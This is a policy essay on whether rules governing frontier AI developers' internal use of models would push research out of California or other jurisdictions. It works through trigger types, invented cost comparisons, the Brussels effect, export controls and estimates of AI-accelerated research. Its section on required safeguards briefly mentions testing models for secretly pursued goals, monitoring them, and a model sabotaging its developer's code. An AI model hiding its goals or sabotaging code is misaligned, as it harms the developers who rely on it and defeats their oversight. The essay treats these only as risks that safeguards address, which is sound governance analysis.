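Some well-known departures from California did not relocate research. In July 2024 Musk said he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas, citing a Californian law on schools and pupils' gender identity. The headquarters moved, but engineers stayed in California. X closed its San Francisco office and sent the staff to San Jose and to a building in Palo Alto that it shared with xAI.

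Tax explains other departures. At the end of 2025, Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, moved several of their personal companies out of California. Campaigners had proposed a one-off tax on billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, which was also the day SB 53 took effect. A count of departures around that date would include these companies, although Google's laboratories did not move.

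## What the pattern predicts for rules on internal use

Complying with California's SB 53 costs a large developer very little, and developers might respond differently to a stricter rule on internal use. The table compares the main cases by trigger and by whether moving research would have ended the company's duties.

| Case | Trigger | What the rule restricted | Response | Would moving research have brought relief? |
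|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | Market, plus Google's Dublin office | Use of personal data | Short delay, new notices and settings | No |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Market, plus Meta's Dublin office | Use of personal data | Withheld from European developers | No |
| Apple's Siri AI | Market and company size | Keeping iPhone functions from rivals | Withheld from iPhones and iPads | No |
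| Uber's test cars | Place | Testing on California's roads | Moved the cars to Arizona | Yes |
| BASF's modified crops | Market, and place for field trials | Selling and planting the crops | Dropped European crops, moved a headquarters and some jobs | Only for field trials |
| RSA's encryption software | Place, and the use of US staff or technology | Exporting strong encryption | Started new development in Australia | Yes, with new staff and code |
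| Chinese AI developers | Place, then company headquarters from November 2026 | Supply of advanced chips | Trained models in Southeast Asia | Yes, until November 2026 |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nationality and place | Foreigners' access to the models | Withdrew both models from customers | No |
| California's SB 53 | Company size and computing power | Internal use, among other things | Published safety frameworks | Probably not, for models sold in California |

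Google, Meta and Apple had nothing to gain by moving research and left it in place, while Uber, RSA and the Chinese developers had something to gain and each moved some of its work elsewhere. The table contains no developer that faced an expensive rule on its own research, could have escaped the rule by moving, and stayed. Such a case would be the best evidence that a strict rule on internal use does not lead developers to relocate research.

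### The reply to the offshoring objection

Those who answer the offshoring objection with the European record reason as follows:

1. When European rules applied to their products, companies withheld some of the products.
2. They did not move their research.
3. Rules on internal use resemble those European rules.
4. Developers would therefore keep their research in place under rules on internal use.

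Companies have withheld products from the EU, though GovAI found that about nine in ten language models reached it on time. Companies also appear to have kept their research where it was, although most of it was already outside the EU. The prediction for rules on internal use also assumes that those rules are like the ones companies have already responded to, so someone could accept both points and still reject it.

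Rules on sales and rules on internal use differ in how a company can avoid them. Apple could leave Siri AI off European phones and keep developing it in California. Suppose instead that California required approval before a developer let a new model rewrite its training code. The model's users would be the developer's own engineers in San Francisco, so the developer would have no foreign customers to cut off. Keeping the model off the market would not avoid the rule either, because the duty would begin before anyone tried to sell it.

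The nearest equivalent to geofencing would be to block the model in one office. A company with 20 researchers in Paris and 2,000 in California could do that with fairly little disruption if France passed the rule, but if California passed it, the company would be blocking most of its research. It would then have to comply, fight the rule or move the work.

Even in Europe, companies may not always avoid regulation by withholding a model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that the AI Act exempts whatever they keep in-house.

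None of this proves the offshoring objection, because the European cases show only what companies did when they had a cheap way to avoid the rules. Without one, they might leave or comply, depending on which costs less.

### A cost comparison with invented figures

The dollar figures in this comparison are hypothetical. An AI company makes a profit of $300 million a year in the EU from its only product. A new EU product rule would force it to redesign the product at a cost of $400 million a year. The company withholds the product from the EU, because losing the profit there costs $100 million a year less than the redesign.

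Moving its laboratory would cost the company $2 billion, or $400 million a year over five years. The company would also lose $500 million a year in productivity as teams split up and some researchers refused to go, bringing the total to $900 million a year. The product rule would still apply after the move, so the company has no reason to consider it.

Suppose the country where the laboratory is located regulates internal use, with a place trigger. If the rule costs the company $40 million a year, the company obeys, because moving would cost $900 million a year. If the rule costs $1 billion a year, the company saves $100 million a year by moving. A long record of companies obeying $40 million rules would not show whether they would leave over a more expensive one, because companies willing to leave at $900 million and companies that would never leave would both have obeyed.

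The result changes with the trigger. For a rule on internal use that costs $1 billion a year, the company's options are these:

| What brings the company under the rule | Cheapest way to escape | Yearly cost of escaping | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the country | Move the laboratory | $900 million | Moves |
| Selling in the country, where it earns $300 million | Stop selling there | $300 million | Stops selling, keeps the laboratory |
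| Either working or selling in that country | Move and stop selling | $1.2 billion | Complies |
| Selling in a country where it earns $6 billion | Stop selling there | $6 billion | Complies |

Under a market trigger, a company that moved its laboratory but kept selling would pay $900 million for the move and still owe the $1 billion. Moving would help only if the company also stopped selling there. A small market by itself gives a government little leverage over the company, but a government that uses both triggers can enforce a rule that would fail under either one alone.

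A company trigger usually has this combined effect. It also covers developers that could otherwise escape regulation without relocating. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), who propose such a trigger in the Carnegie paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer using a regulated model to discover a better design for its next one. The next model might then need so little computing power to train that it fell below the legal threshold. They think o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, although it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A threshold based on the company's total spending would still cover the developer.

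A real company would also consider whether the destination might copy the rule. If the destination did so after two years, the imaginary company would have spent $2 billion on the move and lost $1 billion in productivity to avoid the rule for two years. That is $1.5 billion a year, more than the rule would have cost. The risk is realistic, since New York adopted most of SB 53 within months of California.

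### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU standards spread through global markets without other governments agreeing to them. In her account, the effect depends partly on whether the target of a rule can move. A company cannot move Europe's consumers to a country with laxer standards, so it must meet the EU's standards or stop selling to them. But owners of capital can invest it elsewhere if a government taxes or restricts it too heavily.

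Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this account to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They expected companies to use one version worldwide when separate versions would have to diverge early in development. They also suggested that the Digital Markets Act might have more effect than the AI Act on how large technology companies deploy AI in Europe. Apple's later decisions fit that suggestion well.

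A laboratory is more like capital than like consumers, because it can move to another country. If a rule on internal use has only a place trigger, a company can escape it by moving its laboratory and still sell to the country's customers. The Brussels effect therefore gives no reason to expect companies to obey such a rule, however many customers the country has. It does give a reason if the rule has a market trigger, because a company that moved its laboratory would still be covered unless it also gave up those customers.

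The cost of keeping two versions matters inside a company too. Engineers in San Francisco and London often work on the same code. If California required a developer to log everything its internal models did, the developer might do the same in London rather than maintain two sets of tools. It would be less likely to extend a three-month approval process to London, because it could save a lot by treating the offices differently.

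A market trigger also works only while a company wants to sell in the market it covers. Stix and colleagues argue that automated research could create a "winner takes all" race, in which developers might cut back on releases. A developer that no longer needed customers could ignore a market trigger. For now, developers depend on sales, and on investors who expect sales, to pay for their computing power.

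### How far research responds to cost

The most directly relevant economic studies are about taxes, not safety rules. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2015) examines how top tax rates affect where the best 1% of inventors live. It found that when the share of income these inventors keep after tax rises by 1%, the number living in their home country rises by about 0.03%, and the number of foreign inventors in a country rises by about 1%.

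Suppose a country raises its top tax rate from 40% to 46%. A top earner then keeps 54 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, which is 10% less. By these estimates, the country would lose about 0.3% of its own best inventors and about 10% of the foreign ones.

Up to 70% of technical staff in the leading frontier laboratories are foreign-born, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. Some have become citizens or settled permanently, so they may behave more like the domestic inventors. Akcigit and colleagues also found that inventors respond less to a country's taxes when their employer does more of its research there. That should keep many researchers in California. A rule on internal use would not reduce anyone's pay, but a researcher who had to work with an older model might still look for another job.

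Research budgets move more readily than people do. Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor* used differences in research tax credits between US states from 1981 to 2004 to estimate how the cost of research affects where companies do it. When research became 1% more expensive in a state, companies eventually did about 2.5% less of it there, and they did about 2.7% more when it became 1% more expensive in neighbouring states. Companies seem mostly to have moved spending between states, with little change in the total.

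If the same figures applied to AI, a rule that raised the cost of research by 2% in California alone would eventually cut research there by about 5%. But the states in Wilson's data were competing for ordinary corporate research, much of which a company could do equally well at several sites. Frontier AI developers already pay very high salaries and rents to be in the San Francisco area, so they evidently value something there that they cannot easily get elsewhere.

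The estimates also show a weakness in the cost comparison, which assumes the laboratory moves entirely or not at all. The imaginary company would move everything only if a rule cost it $900 million a year. But it might hire its next hundred researchers in another state for a much smaller saving, because no current employee would have to move. If a rule on internal use drives research away, the shift will probably start this way, and outsiders will find it hard to see.

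### Data centres abroad

A developer can also put its computers in another country without moving its staff. ControlAI suggests that US companies could build data centres in the United Arab Emirates or China. Chinese developers have already shown that a few engineers can carry out a training run abroad after colleagues in China have prepared it.

Whether relocation would free a company from a rule on internal use depends on which location the law refers to. If the law covers running a model on machines in California, the developer could run it in Abu Dhabi and keep every researcher in San Francisco. If it covers people in California who direct a model, the location of the machines makes no difference. To keep its rule effective, a legislature would therefore have to cover the staff as well as the computers.

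Automation makes it even harder to establish where a model is used. If a model in Abu Dhabi plans and runs experiments for a week, and an engineer in San Francisco then spends ten minutes reading the results, a court might struggle to say where the company used the model. Automated research could also make relocation easier, because a laboratory that needs fewer people has fewer to persuade to move.

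### Chips, finance and export controls

Moving a whole frontier company out of the United States would be extremely difficult. Some Europeans hoped to attract Anthropic after the Pentagon moved to bar its contractors from using the company's models, and Leicht considered the idea in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*. Anthropic was about to receive around a million Trainium2 chips through a single Amazon project, while the EU's public AI computing centres together had about 57,000 AI chips. The comparison is rough because chips differ in power, but Europe could not have closed that gap in a year or two. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares in New York, and a move would have forced it to win over investors again.

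Leicht thought a gradual shift much more feasible, in which American developers would put a sizeable minority of their computing power and business in allied countries. That would be enough for a company to run some experiments where a location-based rule didn't apply.

The US government could also stop a company from leaving. Redwood Research argues that the president could use export controls to keep the chips in the country, and emergency economic powers to block the payments and transfers that a move would require. Smugglers usually move chips a few thousand at a time, while a frontier developer would need millions. If the developer abandoned its chips and started again abroad, the government could press manufacturers not to supply it. The Biden administration also tried to limit gradual moves with a rule, since withdrawn, that would have required companies to keep at least half of their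 computing power in the US.

Individuals would be harder to stop. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, its author, from Redwood Research, agreed that staff could probably move abroad and join foreign companies, but not take their former employer's intellectual property with them. Researchers who remember how a model works could still save a foreign rival a lot of time.

These obstacles apply to leaving the United States, and they depend on a president who wants to prevent it. They would not stop a developer from moving work from California to Texas, where it could use the same chips, banks and investors. They also would not stop an American company from closing a laboratory in Paris and bringing the jobs home, which the White House might welcome.

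The offshoring objection is therefore weak against a US federal rule. Relocation is a more serious problem for a single state whose rule applies only to work done there. However, Congress could still regulate work that moved from California to Texas, so the move would not lead to the objection's worst outcome, development that escapes American control altogether.

### What a delay to internal use could cost

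Delaying a European product launch by three months loses a company three months of European sales, whereas being unable to use its newest model for that long may put it behind in developing the next one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on how much that could matter.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team from METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives as March 2024 to October 2025. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

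As a rough estimate, if Anthropic's old pace of progress was 1 and its current pace is 2, AI assistance accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without it, the pace would fall to about 1.2, which is 40% slower. Three months without any AI assistance would set the company back by about five weeks of progress at its current pace.

The true figure could be much lower or somewhat higher. Lorica reports that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in each case, losing it would slow progress by 7% to 52%, or by 23% if the 1.4 estimate is right. Outsiders cannot check the rest of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

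Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes in three steps:

- Progress comes from using more computing power in training and from better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
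- Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase requires four to nine times as much labour.
- Easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. To keep up the faster pace, AI may by now have to multiply researchers' labour by about ten.

Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. The calculated loss of about 40% is a better guide than nine-tenths to how much progress the company would give up by losing AI. The tenfold figure describes labour, and computing power for experiments would still limit how fast the company made discoveries.

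A rule requiring approval before use would slow research less than that, because staff could keep using the previous model while they waited. Suppose the newest model raises the pace of research from 1.8 to 2. Waiting three months for approval would slow research by 10% during that time, a loss of about nine days. If a new model arrived every three months and each took three months to approve, staff would always be one model behind, and the loss would be about five weeks a year. The loss could also grow over time, since staff use each model to help build the next.

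If the imaginary company values a year of research at $5 billion, it would leave at any slowdown above 18%, because the loss would then exceed the $900 million a year it would pay to move. It would stay if the slowdown were 10%, which would cost it $500 million a year, but leave if it were 20%, which would cost $1 billion.

Moving also slows research, so it becomes more expensive as research becomes more valuable. The company's lost productivity of $500 million was 10% of the value of its research. If that value rose to $20 billion, the same disruption would cost $2 billion a year, and the total cost of moving would be $2.4 billion. The company would then move only if a rule slowed its research by more than 12%. However valuable its research became, it would not move to escape a rule that slowed it by less than the 10% lost by moving.

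Over a long enough period, moving would look better, because the rule would outlast the disruption. But developers that expect the next year or two to decide the race have little use for relief in five years. Leicht made this point about Anthropic, which he thought was unlikely to accept a large temporary loss of competitiveness. Urgency gives developers more reason to fight a delay, but it doesn't make them much more likely to relocate.

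### Reporting duties

Developers would almost certainly obey a duty to report on internal use and keep their research where it is, whichever trigger the law used. SB 53 is better evidence for this than the European product cases because it covers internal use directly. Developers would probably write general reports, choose narrow definitions and lobby for a lighter federal law.

The prediction is less certain if a law requires companies to publish details of their research. Anthropic said its redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping such information secret might be worth far more to a company than the cost of writing a report. The company would probably go to court before it moved its research, and it would have little reason to move if the law applied to any large developer selling in the territory.

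### Required safeguards

A stricter law could regulate how developers use their models internally, perhaps through measures that Stix and colleagues recommend. Before staff use a model, developers would test whether it secretly pursues its own goals. They would also limit access to people who need it and monitor what the model does. An internal board would oversee decisions about use.

If a rule had a company or market trigger and applied in a large market, developers would probably comply and keep their laboratories where they are. Monitoring requires money and computing power, but it need not delay the use of a new model for long. Companies would also benefit from monitoring, since a model that sabotaged their code could do them serious damage.

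A place trigger in one US state would probably lead some research to grow elsewhere. Developers would keep their main laboratories but might put new teams in other states, as Wilson's estimates suggest. In a country where a developer has only a small office, it might block its strongest model and let staff there use an older one. A count of laboratory closures would miss both responses.

These predictions assume that the safeguards slow research by a few per cent. A rule that required a person to check every action would slow research far more, because a model can take thousands of actions in a day. Developers would respond to such a rule much as they would to a long delay.

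### Approval before use

European product delays are least useful for predicting how developers would respond to a rule that makes them wait for permission. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes a proposal that comes close to such a rule, which would require laboratories to evaluate internal models before using them to develop their successors. Lorica considers this more practical than banning AI systems from improving themselves, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model had met them. The rule would work like a required safeguard if the developer decided, but if a government agency did, the burden would depend mainly on how long the agency took.

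China shows that a government can review models on a large scale. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 generative AI models had completed its filing process by the end of 2025, and conclude that review before deployment can coexist with a fast-moving industry. But China's process applies to services for the public, so a Chinese developer can use a model internally while waiting for the review. An approval rule for internal use would prevent that.

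If one US state required approval and used a place trigger, developers would probably start using their newest models in other states within months. They could begin with the data centres and staff they already had there, and most of their researchers might never have to move. A three-month wait for every new model would probably be enough to cause this, but a review of a few days would be unlikely to.

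A federal rule that covered any large developer working or selling in the United States would probably keep the laboratories in the country, even if reviews were slow. A developer that moved abroad would still be covered if it sold to American customers, and the government could stop it from taking its chips. Developers would instead file lawsuits, lobby and argue over what counts as a new model. For example, a company that updates a model every day could argue that none of the updates is large enough to need approval.

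American developers have smaller research sites in the EU. If an approval rule applied only to internal use there, European researchers would probably lose access to the newest models until approval came, and developers would have a reason to hire in London or Zurich instead of Paris. If the rule also covered every company that sells AI in the EU, developers would have to choose between accepting the delay in California and giving up their European customers. Many would threaten to leave the European market, and a few might do so if reviews took months, but they would have no reason to move their American laboratories.
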